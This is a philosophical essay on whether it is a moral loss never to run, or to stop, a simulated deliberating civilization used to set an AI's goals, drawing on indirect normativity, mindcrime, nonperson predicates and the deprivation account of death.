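# Is It a Moral Loss Not to Instantiate a Deliberating Civilization?

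## What a deliberating civilization is, and what losing one could mean

A deliberating civilization is a hypothetical or simulated community whose long reflection somebody uses to decide what to bring about in the world. The idea comes from artificial intelligence researchers who wanted to give a very capable machine a good goal without writing that goal down. The machine would do what people concluded after thinking the matter over for as long as they needed, in better conditions than anyone has ever had. Nobody has built such a civilization. The best-known versions are thought experiments and design proposals, and even the most precise of them requires a computer that could not exist.

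The members of such a community, the deliberators, might choose an outcome that doesn't include them, perhaps because they conclude that other people would live better lives. Suppose somebody then brings about that outcome and never instantiates the deliberators, meaning never runs or builds them. The moral question is whether the world has lost anything. Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people or different numbers of people exist, has most of the tools needed to answer it, but its practitioners disagree about which ones to use.

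### Fixing a goal indirectly

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity*, a short reference entry, contrasts it with direct specification, in which designers state the values themselves. With the indirect approach, designers point to whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, without specifying what that is. Similarly, a woman's will could leave her money to whichever charity her sister judges best after a year of research, instead of naming one. The executor wouldn't yet know which charity that would be, but could already rule out the obvious frauds.

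Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, gives a compact version in the Arbital note *Indirect decision theory*. It uses a function U that assigns a number to every possible world *w*. Nobody knows a formula for U, so Christiano defines U(*w*) as how good he would judge *w* to be after an ideal process of reflection. The AI should then take the action with the highest expected value of U. It has to work from guesses about U, as the executor works from guesses about the sister.

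The note then describes a more modest function, U′, which scores actions instead of worlds. Whole worlds are so large that people judging them might have to think long enough to become very different people. Actions are more familiar, and a process that scores them needs to be only as wise as the AI it guides. That is a far lower standard than Christiano would set for a process that is to take charge of the entire future. Perhaps a few sensible people with plenty of time could meet the lower standard, while judging whole futures seems to require a civilization.

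All of this concerns what to build an AI to do. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes this engineering proposal from the ethical theory that "right" simply means whatever such reflection would conclude. A person can accept the proposal without accepting the theory, because they may think long reflection is the best available guide to what is good and still think the deliberators could get it wrong.

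### Coherent extrapolated volition

The earliest well-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), starts with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A fulfills his request but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to pick box A, from his volition, which is what he would pick if he knew where the diamond was.

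In the box example, the gap between the two is tiny. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what code a safe AI should run. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different educations would probably lead him to different answers, and the present Fred might not recognize any of the resulting versions of himself.

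Coherent extrapolated volition applies the idea to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would want under a list of conditions, which Yudkowsky explains phrase by phrase. The boxes example illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would see a much simpler way after another week of thought. For "were more the people we wished we were", Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has made up the danger, and he himself believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified at the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition, even though he has decided on it.

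The next phrase, "had grown up farther together", introduces something like a civilization. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to model how people affect one another as they mature, including the social forces that make them nicer, rather than what each person would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell.

The remaining conditions are rules for turning many volitions into one course of action. The AI acts where the extrapolated wishes agree, and it leaves options open where humanity's path depends on choices people have yet to make. Strength counts as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference in 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. People's wishes also determine which of their desires the extrapolation uses and whether the procedure may rewrite itself.

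Yudkowsky saw that this could lead far from anything people now recognize. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person whose volition it is. At the greatest distance, the present-day person finds it "blankly incomprehensible". As a safeguard, he requires more agreement to steer the future into a narrow target than to steer it away from one, and he has distance weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't". Suppose there were an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake enormously, for no reason we could follow. That would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying the world's cheesecake, but perhaps a poor reason to fill anyone's life with it.

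These safeguards protect people alive now from the decisions of their distant, extrapolated selves. Whether anyone owes those selves anything depends on whether the extrapolation ever produces people.

Some recent work has moved away from this approach. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats Yudkowsky's proposal as an ancestor but doesn't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint, and its target is a messy group of actors with different goals. Someone who agrees has less use for a deliberating civilization, but for those who still want one, it remains an open question whether failing to instantiate it would be a moral loss.

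### One person and an unlimited computer

Yudkowsky uses "something complicated" as a placeholder for the central part of his procedure. Christiano (2012) tried to be exact in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. To his knowledge, the result was the first precise statement of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to a terrible outcome if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he doesn't think it adequately solves the problem of controlling AI.

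The construction starts with a single human. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 21*, which follows Bostrom's account of the proposal, describes collecting high-resolution data about a real person and defining the virtual human as the simplest system that would match the data. The definition requires the simplest system because infinitely many systems could fit any finite set of recordings. It specifies that system without anyone having to find or run it, just as "the googolth prime number" specifies a number that nobody has calculated.

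The virtual human can run any program on a computer with unlimited speed and memory, which is also defined mathematically. A careless person could start a program that never ends, and the whole definition would then never produce a result. A fixed limit on the number of steps in every program would prevent this, but it would also block very long computations that the person has good reason to run. The safeguard can only be partial, such as a protected mode that stops any program still running after a million years.

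One person with an infinite computer wouldn't be much of a moral authority. They could grow lonely or resentful, or get absorbed in entertainment and never return to the question. The construction therefore lets them build a pleasant place to live and fill it with copies of themselves, emulations of other people, and even people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Those people can found institutions and check one another's reasoning for as long as they like. This society is the deliberating civilization, and the original human is its founder. The founder's task is demanding, because they must keep their own values steady while starting a society whose values must also stay steady.

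The final part is the output, which in the simplest version is a value function: the virtual human reports a score for each way the world might go. In Christiano's formalization, the output is a single number between 0 and 1, which the deliberators can set after working out what the AI on the outside does. That AI is a separate agent whose only aim is to make the number high. It can't calculate the number, because that would take the unlimited computer, but it can reason about it. For example, it can easily infer that the deliberators would almost certainly give a low score to a world in which the AI tortures people, whatever else they come to value. It makes a large moral difference whether an AI could rely on such reasoning alone or would in practice end up running some of the civilization.

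The AI acts on what the deliberators decide, and the two need not exist in the same world. The construction doesn't require the deliberators to include themselves in the outcome or to exclude themselves. If they were selfish, they could have the AI build a world for them and neglect the flesh-and-blood humans who started the process. They could also leave themselves out. A person who finds an infinitely powerful computer on their desk will soon work out that the situation is hypothetical, and this might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. If the deliberators then choose a world of other people, those people are their successors and supersede them, since the chosen outcome exists and the deliberators don't.

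### The ghost civilization

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more personal version of the same figure. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) is mostly about whether an idealized version of yourself can settle what you ought to value. Near the end, he describes a ghost of himself that he sometimes consults in imagination. The ghost has left his body and never tires. It can go anywhere in space and time, rewind history, change a detail and watch what follows. It's alone and not much cleverer than he is, and he trusts it partly because it's so ordinary.

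Then he gives the ghost more freedom. It can copy itself and have its own realm, with any technology it wants. It can meet actual and merely possible humans and bring them into the realm, and it can create new people and creatures. It can build a parliament, a civilization or a brain the size of a galaxy. When it has done as much of this as it wants, it reports back on what it values.

When Carlsmith introduces the solitary ghost, he stipulates that "the ghost's activity somehow doesn't have any moral significance". This is harmless for his purpose, because he wants to know how much authority the ghost's report should have, and any moral harm involved in producing it would be a distraction. The stipulation is also easy to grant when one ghost is drifting about and looking at things. It is harder to grant once there are many ghosts and they are creating people. Carlsmith says he can root for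 the ghosts, and admire them where they are compassionate and brave. He also hopes for a "responsible ghost system" to look after the new creatures and to watch over ghosts who try risky changes to their own minds. It's hard to see what such a system would be responsible for if nothing that happens in the ghosts' realm matters morally.

That isn't an inconsistency in the essay, since you can stipulate anything in a thought experiment. But anyone who seriously proposes to consult a deliberating civilization, and then to bring about a world without it, can't just stipulate the claim. They need it to be true, or they need to know what would be lost if it's false.

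### Three things that "loss" can mean

Suppose a novelist has one free year and ideas for two books, a family saga and a thriller, and she writes the saga. If the thriller would have been a better use of the year, her choice brought a net loss, because the outcome was worse overall than another she could have had.

Suppose instead that she chose well. The thriller still doesn't exist, and it would have had a plot and a detective that the saga lacks. It is a forgone good, something valuable that an available alternative has and the chosen outcome lacks. Nearly every choice, including the best ones, forgoes some good, so a forgone good is not by itself a reason to blame anyone.

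Her friend Tom, a retired policeman, spent his evenings for two years preparing case notes because she had promised him she would write the thriller. Tom is worse off, and she has arguably wronged him. He suffers a personal loss even if the saga was the right book to write.

Net loss and personal loss are hard to tell apart in everyday cases, because there is nearly always someone who could be worse off. For example, people who like thrillers exist whether or not a novelist writes one, so they can be worse off if she doesn't. Philosophers disagree about cases where no one exists in both outcomes. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse, or an act wrong, only if it is worse for someone or wrongs someone. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be worse even if no particular person is worse off in it. Someone who feels a pang at the thought of billions of deliberators who never got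 to live may therefore be right that a good was forgone, but wrong to infer that anybody was harmed or that the world went worse than it might have.

### The ten-billion case

A numerical example helps distinguish these claims. It uses a scale of lifetime welfare on which a life at zero is neutral, neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. Every life in the example is well above zero.

| Outcome | Who lives | Lifetime welfare of each person | When it is available |
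|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberators only | 10 billion deliberators | 60 | Always |
| Successors only | 10 billion successors | 80 | Always |
| Both | 10 billion deliberators and 10 billion successors | 60 for deliberators, 80 for successors | Only if there is room for 20 billion people |

The deliberators choose "successors only". The figures are stipulated, since nobody can measure a life to the nearest ten points. The example also assumes that one person's 60 means the same as another's, that the choice affects no third party, and that the outcomes take the same resources to bring about.

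The ten-billion case also assumes that the successors are people whose lives go very well. This separates the loss of the deliberators from doubts about whether the chosen world is worth anything. Such doubts can arise because a very long reflection might favour a world with nobody in it. Carlsmith imagines a galaxy-sized descendant of himself whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. When asked whether any of it is conscious, the descendant thinks the closest short answer is no.

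The complaint depends heavily on whether there is room for everyone. If the world can hold only 10 billion people, every deliberator takes the place of a successor who would have had a better life. The absent deliberators are still a forgone good, but it's difficult to argue from welfare alone that leaving them out made things worse. If the world can hold 20 billion, leaving them out makes no successor better off, and 10 billion good lives go unlived. The charge of net loss is strongest in this second case, though a defender of the person-affecting view will ask who has lost.

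We can't tell that from the table, because two quite different histories fit it. In the first, an AI worked out what the deliberators would conclude, and no deliberator ever had a thought or a feeling. Bringing about "successors only" then means leaving 10 billion merely possible people uncreated, as every couple does on a small scale with the children they don't have. In the second, somebody ran the civilization in full. Its members have spent a thousand years arguing, changing their minds and making friends, and bringing about "successors only" means stopping them. The welfare figures can be the same in both histories, but the second involves something that looks a lot like killing, and 10 billion people for whom it could be a personal loss, while the first may involve no such people. Carlsmith's stipulation is plausible in the first history and very hard to believe in the second.

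The first question is whether the deliberators ever existed. If they did, the next is what stopping, storing or replacing them does to them. If they didn't, it is whether a person who never exists can be worse off for it. Successors complicate the comparison because they are different people from the deliberators, and an outcome in which a person lives can't be better for that person, at least in any ordinary sense, than one in which somebody else lives instead. The next question, an old puzzle about having children, is whether failing to create a good life counts against a choice in the way that creating a miserable one does. Impersonal theories are then used to estimate how much value is missing, in figures where possible. Once it's clear what the deliberators were choosing to give up, it is easier to judge how far their own choice settles the matter. Since moral theories give conflicting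 answers about the ten-billion case, anyone who has to decide will also need a way to act despite the disagreement.

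## Did the deliberators ever exist? Predicting a civilization and running it

An AI whose job is to bring about whatever a deliberating civilization would choose has to find out what that is, or at least guess well. It could reason about the civilization from the outside, compute a partial model of it, or run it in full. The executor who has to guess which charity the sister would pick has much the same options. He can rule out the frauds without picturing her, imagine her reading the accounts of two hospitals and guess which would annoy her, or ask her to spend a year on the research.

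The executor's mental picture of the sister has far too little detail to be a second person, so nobody worries about what happens to it when he stops thinking about her. An AI's model of her could be much more detailed. That detail matters if the right program running on a computer would have experiences, which many philosophers accept and some deny. If it would, running the full civilization creates the deliberators, while reasoning about them abstractly doesn't. Partial models are harder to judge because nobody knows how much detail a model needs to be a person.

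### How far reasoning can get

In 2012, readers of Christiano's proposal argued online about whether the AI would ever need to run the program that defines its goal. One thought it baroque to hand a problem to simulated people who don't exist, on hardware that doesn't exist either, and assumed that trying it would take enormous computing power. Another replied that the AI only has to reason about what the program would probably output, so programmers could give this goal to an AI that starts out on weak hardware. A third agreed in principle but thought the AI might have to run the program in practice, and might use up the universe doing so. That reader was concerned about resources, but if the AI has to run the program, there may also be people inside it.

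How much the AI can predict by reasoning depends on the question. It can easily predict that the deliberators would reject torture, because nearly everyone who has thought about torture rejects it. In the ten-billion case, it has to predict that they would choose a world without themselves after a very long argument. This is harder because people who think about such choices today disagree, so the AI has no consensus to extend. Christiano's construction doesn't rule out acting on a rough guess, but a better guess helps the AI reach its goal, and a more detailed model is an obvious way to get one.

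Yudkowsky had already addressed this question in 2004. Readers often asked what would happen if nobody could model people without simulating them in so much detail that the simulation became a person. He answered that he can imagine other people, at least approximately, without creating anyone in his imagination. Perfect prediction was impossible anyway, because quantum events would make the model and the original diverge. He hoped instead for predictions about humanity as a whole. For example, an approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that, in a perfect one, between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. He thought this might be enough for what he called emergency first aid, and for writing a better procedure to replace the initial one.

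An insurer does something similar when it predicts how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. But the customers' deaths are mostly independent, whereas deliberators influence one another. One of them might find an argument in the six-hundredth year that changes everybody's mind. A statistical forecast could miss this unless it modelled the argument, and perhaps the person who thought of it.

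Yudkowsky himself worried that banning sentient models might bias the results or keep the extrapolation from getting started. It might also block particular moral questions, including what makes a simulation sentient. He closed with "Ask me again about this problem in a year." He was more relaxed elsewhere in the same text, where he said the extrapolation wouldn't need to be extremely detailed but might be anyway, since he saw no reason to avoid it. The chance that the detail would amount to people is a fairly good reason to avoid it.

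### Models detailed enough to be people

Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains a term Bostrom suggested for cases where an AI's own thinking does moral harm, for example because it contains trillions of conscious beings who are suffering. This could happen without anyone intending it, because an AI that needs to predict people has a reason to model them closely. Some standard methods of prediction run many possible versions of a system and keep the ones that fit the evidence. The task could be as ordinary as working out what the writer of a toaster oven's instructions meant.

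Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, compares this with the history of astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with cycles and epicycles that didn't look much like the solar system. Later astronomers modeled a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, accurately enough to deduce Neptune from the errors in its expected path. The most accurate model of a person might also have to work this way. If you asked such a model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reasons that he would. This would matter morally if the model were a person, even if it weren't the same person as Yudkowsky.

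One objection is that an efficient AI might never consider one exact human being, because it could handle the probabilities of many possible human beings together, as a pollster handles "voters under thirty". Yudkowsky replies that this would be very convenient, but asks how anyone knows it. An element that a programmer has labelled "abstract" still affects the computation, and the whole system may still be sentient. This is a good answer to somebody who claims to be certain that such models aren't people, but it gives no reason to think that they usually are.

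The danger is greater with a deliberating civilization than with a toaster, because the AI needs to predict what the people in it think. Deliberation can also go in many directions. Arbital notes that an AI could consider many possible versions of each human, so the size of the real population doesn't limit the number of models. Suppose the AI follows 1,000 ways the discussion might go, each in enough detail to make its 10 billion participants people. It has then created 10 trillion people who aren't counted in the table for the ten-billion case, and it stops simulating most of them as soon as their version of events looks unlikely.

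### A test that may err in one direction only

Yudkowsky's proposed remedy is a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI applies to a program before running it. The test must return 1 for any person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else. A 0 therefore guarantees that the program is not a person, but a program that gets a 1 might or might not be one.

| | Test returns 0 | Test returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
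| **The program is a person** | Forbidden error | Correct |
| **The program is not a person** | Correct | Permitted error: the AI loses a program it could safely have used |

A cautious mushroom picker follows a rule of this kind. She may throw away many good mushrooms because she isn't sure of them, but she must never keep a poisonous one. She doesn't need a complete theory of mushrooms to do this. Similarly, Yudkowsky thinks that in principle we only need to understand consciousness well enough to know when it's absent. Several tests can be combined, since a reliable 0 from any one of them is enough to clear a program.

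It's easy to write a nonperson predicate that never mistakes a person for a nonperson, because it can simply return 1, meaning "possibly a person", for everything. A useful test has to identify some complicated programs as nonpersons, including ones that predict human beings reasonably well, and Yudkowsky admits that he has no such test.

You can't declare a whole category of programs safe based on its subject matter. Arbital points out that even a model of how stars and planets attract one another could, if it were big enough, encode a computer, and the computer could encode people. Searching for good predictions makes this worse. If the rules block the direct ways of modelling a human, the best remaining predictor may well be a program that contains a person in a form the test doesn't detect. The test must also avoid creating people itself, which it could do by running a program to find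 out whether the program is conscious.

Recent work on AI systems helps a little with the question of what to test for. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which tries to forecast how many such minds there will be, defines them by traits that observers can check, because it's easier to tell which systems look like moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake) than which ones are. It also notes that today's AI systems are moral patients only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. This is mildly reassuring about an AI that predicts people today. But checking for these traits doesn't give us a nonperson predicate, because a model hidden inside a larger program might be a person without showing any of them.

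Even a perfect test for consciousness might not show which programs are moral patients. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems could have moral standing even if they never had any experience. On that view, a test that clears every unconscious program would sometimes make the forbidden error. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions the opposite possibility, that a conscious system might not be a moral patient, for instance if none of its experiences felt good or bad. A test that flagged such a system would make only the permitted error. Deliberators who argue, hope and make friends would probably be moral patients on either view if the AI ran them in full. The disagreement matters more for the rough versions of them that an AI might use to save time.

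Some people would prefer a graded test. One online commenter suggested estimating both the probability that a simulation matters morally and the quality of its life. The commenter thought a 35% chance that a few simulations mattered as much as humans would be acceptable if their experiences were pleasant and the AI needed them to work out how to help the outside world. That seems reasonable for a few simulations, but with 10 billion, the expected number that matter as much as humans is 3.5 billion, and whoever runs the program needs a view about what they are owed.

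### Could the AI work it out for itself?

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked why humans had to solve the problem in advance, when a friendly AI could presumably solve it better. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to come to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. If it tried to predict what humans would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought, it would be modelling people while they thought about their own experience. It would already need to know what makes something a person to do this safely.

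Christiano didn't see why this was a vicious circle. In the comments on Arbital, he asked Yudkowsky to imagine the first AI that could predict Yudkowsky's answers to questions of the form "Might X constitute mindcrime?" The AI would only need to clear most useful computations and flag all the dangerous ones. Christiano asked whether that AI would itself do serious moral harm. Yudkowsky thought it might. He thought predicting his answers well was nearly as hard as building a friendly AI, and that an AI that learned to do it by brute force might easily simulate trillions of versions of him along the way.

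Christiano's answer was that the AI should have preferences about how it thinks as well as about what it does. Suppose its goal is to make the world as good as possible, as judged by an idealized Yudkowsky who has thought for a thousand years. The AI would soon realize, without running one, that this Yudkowsky would be unhappy about a literal simulation of himself. It needs only a primitive grasp of his views to avoid the worst offences, or at least to see that it should ask a human first.

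Yudkowsky was more worried about cases that a crude understanding of sapience would miss. Suppose the AI uses a working definition that covers nearly every sapient program. It avoids those programs and looks for the best predictor among the rest. If the target is a sapient mind, the best remaining predictor is unusually likely to be one of the few sapient programs that the definition left out. It might even be an ordinary mind in disguised code. Recording hours of Yudkowsky's opinions wouldn't necessarily help, because the AI might still be unable to apply them to computer programs.

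Christiano thought the AI could often tell from its reason for running a program whether the program might simulate a person. If the purpose is to predict what a person will do, the AI should already be suspicious. It could also ask about marginal cases, or avoid them, as long as this didn't take too many resources compared with the rest of the project.

Christiano seems right about full runs. An AI that understands its instructions at all should be able to tell that it should ask before running 10 billion people for a thousand years. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against the partial models the AI would turn to next, because they are chosen for how well they substitute for a person. Christiano's clue about reasons isn't much use here, because everything the AI computes about a deliberating civilization is meant to predict what people would do, so the clue would flag all of it.

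Arbital lists some ways to reduce the risk. One is to build an AI that models other minds using only a narrow class of programs that we're fairly sure aren't sentient. That might be enough for an AI that designs bridges, but such an AI would probably be bad at predicting what a civilization would conclude about ethics. Another is to accept a small amount of mindcrime while learning about consciousness, keeping the modelled people happy and storing them instead of deleting them. This means accepting that some of the deliberators exist.

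### Running the same deliberation twice

Suppose an AI does run the civilization, then runs it again to check the result. If both runs start from the same state and the program involves no chance, they will be identical, including every thought. In the ten-billion case, one run contains 10 billion lives at 60 units of welfare each, or 600 billion units in total. Two identical runs are worth 1,200 billion units if duplicates count and 600 billion if they don't.

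Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two separate streams of experience, against Unification, the view that there is only one stream. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On Unification the copy adds no pain, so there is no objection to making it based on how anyone feels. How wrong it is to torture someone would also depend on whether an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. Unification also has odd consequences for ordinary life. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, because it had entered a state that occurs nowhere else in space or time, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a state that some distant brain had already been in.

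The only explicit opinion Bostrom found in the literature, from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, was on the other side. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table and a surgeon who swaps them one small piece at a time. If you start as one of these brains, there seems to be no moment when you move to the other end, yet you finish there, so Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that this is a puzzle about who you are, and that at every moment there are two lumps of brain on the table, each with its own experience, whichever you call yours.

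Bostrom's arguments give good reason to think that a second run contains more experience, but less reason to think that it's worth another 600 billion units. His main moral example is about pain, and someone might think that an extra copy of a miserable life is bad without thinking that an extra copy of a happy life is good. Someone else might value what the deliberators discover or the variety of their lives, and a second run adds neither. Bostrom also sets aside whether two streams of experience mean two persons. If what you regret is that particular people never got to live, it isn't obvious that a second run would add anyone new.

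*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) raises the related question of what it would mean morally to copy an AI system that is a moral patient and run two or more copies from that point. Unification applies only while the copies stay exactly alike, and if they have different conversations, their experiences soon differ.

It also isn't always clear what counts as two runs. Bostrom imagines splitting a computer's copper wires lengthwise. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, and neither does moving the halves apart once there is insulation between them. The second stream of experience must therefore begin when the insulation goes in, because each half could then respond independently to different inputs. So two separate machines run the deliberators twice even if the runs never differ, but thickening one machine's wires doesn't add a run.

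A computer with unreliable parts, which respond partly at random, might by luck go through exactly the right steps. Bostrom thinks any precise level of unreliability at which experience suddenly vanishes would be arbitrary, so he suggests that experience could come in fractional amounts, such as 0.85 of a mind. At that rate, a lucky run of the deliberators would be worth 510 billion units. He also considers the view that there is no fact about whether such a machine runs the program. On either view, somebody could know everything about the hardware and still be unable to give a yes or no answer to whether the deliberators existed.

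Counting subjects is also a problem within a single run. *From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that the ethical stakes depend on how many subjects a system contains, and not only on whether it can be conscious at all. The figure of 600 billion is based on the assumption that a simulation of 10 billion people contains 10 billion subjects.

### If every possible computation exists anyway

On some views of reality, the deliberators exist whatever the AI does. The philosopher David Lewis held that every possible world exists and is as real as ours, though no world can affect another. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that our universe is a mathematical structure and that the other mathematical structures, or at least the computable ones, exist too. A less exotic possibility is that space is infinite. Bostrom observes that random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible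 human brain state somewhere. If any of these views is right, someone might argue that declining to run the deliberators changes nothing, because they are alive elsewhere.

You could try to resist this by limiting what exists. *Pluralistic Existence in Many Many-Worlds* suggests that people can exist only in "causal universes", which a computer could work out in order from local rules, and that most mathematical objects aren't like that. This would rule out people in a large part of the mathematical universe, but it wouldn't rule out the deliberators, because they live inside a program that a computer would run step by step.

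A better response is that the argument proves far too much. If it excuses leaving the deliberators uncreated, it also excuses leaving a child to drown, since in some other world somebody saves a child just like her. The philosopher Robert Adams raised this kind of objection to Lewis. Lewis replied that it's a problem only for an especially pure kind of utilitarian, who wants to maximize the total good regardless of where it is or who gets it, and that everyone else can care about the child in front of them.

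That reply is less comfortable for people who regret the absence of the deliberators. If no deliberator in our world ever had a thought, there is no deliberator here to care about, and the complaint is often just that the total could have been higher, which puts these people close to Lewis's pure utilitarians. They could answer that what happens in other worlds doesn't depend on what we do, so a good life here is one more good life, whatever the others contain. This answer is plausible if the contents of the other worlds are fixed independently of ours. Its meaning is less clear if the collection of worlds already includes every possible life, since the life we create here was always going to be part of it.

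In an infinite universe, Duplication gives them a better answer. A new run of the deliberators produces new streams of experience even if identical ones exist in a distant galaxy, and Bostrom uses this to explain how we can affect what experiences there are. Adding up welfare is still a problem, because infinity plus 600 billion is still infinity. But anyone who adds up welfare across an infinite universe faces that problem, whether they are deciding to build a hospital or to run a civilization.

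Few people who like these views act on them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that if mathematicians discover theorems rather than create them, the whole future of a simulated mind already exists in the same way, so ending the simulation isn't wrong. But the reader added that they weren't convinced enough to end one.

If the deliberators are living somewhere whatever the AI does, then by the same argument so are the successors. Someone who says it is no loss to leave out 10 billion lives at 60, because those lives exist elsewhere, has also given up the reason for creating 10 billion lives at 80.

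## If they existed: stopping, storing and replacing them

Suppose somebody did run the civilization. Ten billion deliberators have each lived 40 of the 100 years they would otherwise live, and they have just settled on "successors only". The operator has her answer and could switch the program off without anyone inside noticing. It isn't obvious what she would be taking from them, leaving aside whether their choice counts as consent.

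The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought death does not harm the person who dies, because a dead person isn't conscious and so can't be badly off. On the deprivation account, which McMahan (1988) defends in *Death and the Value of Life*, death is bad because it deprives the person of good things they would otherwise have had. The deliberators' end can therefore be bad for them on this account even if it is painless and they never know about it.

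### What a deliberator loses

On the account in *Age and Death* (Millum 2015), how good or bad an event is for someone equals the value of her whole life as it actually goes minus the value it would have had without the event. If a deliberator gains 0.6 units of welfare a year, stopping her at year 40 rather than year 100 is worth 24 − 60 = −36 units to her. For 10 billion such deliberators, the total loss is 360 billion units.

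The 100-year figure is only an assumption. Mosakas (2025) uses the deprivation account to argue that a much longer human life would be desirable, and people who live on a computer have no bodies to wear out. If a deliberator could have gone on for 1,000 years at the same rate, stopping her at year 40 deprives her of 576 units.

The loss also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the hardware was going to fail at year 41, the subtraction gives a loss of only 0.6 units. That seems right if the failure was an accident nobody could have prevented, but wrong if two operators each scheduled a shutdown for the same minute, because each could then say that her own shutdown deprived the deliberators of nothing. McMahan recognized that deaths with more than one sufficient cause are a problem for the deprivation account and proposed a solution. In any case, an operator can't excuse herself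 by saying that the electricity contract was about to run out if she let it lapse herself.

Never starting the program would mean missing out on 600 billion units of total welfare, compared with 360 billion for stopping it. But only stopping it deprives anybody, because if the program had never started, no deliberator would have had a life to cut short.

### How much of the loss matters to her at the time

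If the badness of a death depends only on how much good life it takes away, the worst time to die is immediately after conception, when the most life is still to come. Many people find this hard to believe. They think it is worse for a young adult to die than for a newborn, even though the newborn loses more life.

McMahan's later book *The Ethics of Killing* offers an explanation, which Millum defends. How bad a death is depends on how much good the person loses and how closely her mind at the time is connected to the mind that would have enjoyed it. McMahan calls this connection psychological unity, and the strength of a person's "time-relative interest" in a future good depends on it. Unity is greater when more of a person's mental life carries over from one time to the other, when that mental life is richer, and when the earlier and later states refer to each other, for example if she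 makes a plan and later remembers making it.

Millum illustrates the point with a creature that feels pleasure and pain but has no memory, no idea of the future and no lasting traits. It's hard to see why it should matter to that creature whether it lives on or a similar one takes its place. An early embryo has no psychology, so it has no time-relative interest in its future and its death does it no harm (*Stacking time relative interests*, 2019).

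None of this helps the operator much. Millum thinks that an ordinary five-year-old can already have a substantial interest in her future, and the deliberators are 40. Some of them may also have started as copies of adults, with an adult's memories and plans from the first second. After one minute, such a person already has as much reason to care about next year as the original adult does, so stopping her then isn't like an early miscarriage.

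Long reflection might weaken the interest from the other end, since people who think hard for decades change. As a crude illustration, suppose a deliberator keeps 99% of her memories, beliefs and aims from each year to the next, and suppose her interest in a future year is in proportion to what she will have kept by then. McMahan gives no such formula, but it shows roughly how the account works. After 60 years she would keep 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Her interest in the years she loses is then

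0.6 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁶⁰) ≈ 27 units,

compared with 36 on the plain deprivation account. For 10 billion people it comes to about 270 billion, which is still enormous.

Some philosophers reach a similar view by appealing to people's preferences. In a passage that Millum quotes, Peter Singer says that killing a person thwarts many of the most central preferences a being can have, and will often "make nonsense" of what she has been trying to do for months or years. The deliberators are unusual because they have finished the project they were run for, but they presumably have others. For example, one may have promised to teach her niece the cello.

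### Deleting, pausing and storing

Because the deliberators are a program, their operator can delete them or save their exact state and restart them later, choices nobody has with a human body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes death as the irreversible end of the processes that sustain us. By that standard, saved deliberators aren't dead, since somebody can still revive them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, likewise think that a person could survive as an emulation, a detailed computer copy of her brain, much as a patient survives a coma and wakes up.

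On the deprivation account, however, the possibility of waking up is worth nothing to someone who never does.

| What the operator does at year 40 | Lifetime welfare of each deliberator | Loss compared with a full life |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the program for good | 24 | 36 |
| Pauses it, and nobody ever resumes it | 24 | 36 |
| Stores it, with a 50% chance that somebody resumes it | 42 (expected) | 18 (expected) |
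| Stores it, and somebody later resumes it for 60 years | 60 | 0 |

An indefinite pause is therefore as bad for the deliberators as deletion if it never ends. It's also tempting, because the operator can tell herself that she has killed nobody and leave it to someone else to find the money for the remaining 60 years.

A temporary pause may do very little harm if the whole civilization pauses at once. A patient who wakes from a ten-year coma finds that her children have grown up and her husband has remarried. But if everyone pauses and wakes together, their relationships and shared plans, such as a cello lesson, can continue as before. The outside world might have changed, but most of what the deliberators care about would be as they left it.

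Bostrom and Shulman recommend storage even for today's most advanced AI systems, without claiming to know that these are conscious. Ideally, developers would save the full state of each instance when it ends. If that is too expensive, they could keep enough to reconstruct the end state exactly, such as the trained model, the random seeds and the user's inputs. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that about 0.1% of the budget might be reasonable.

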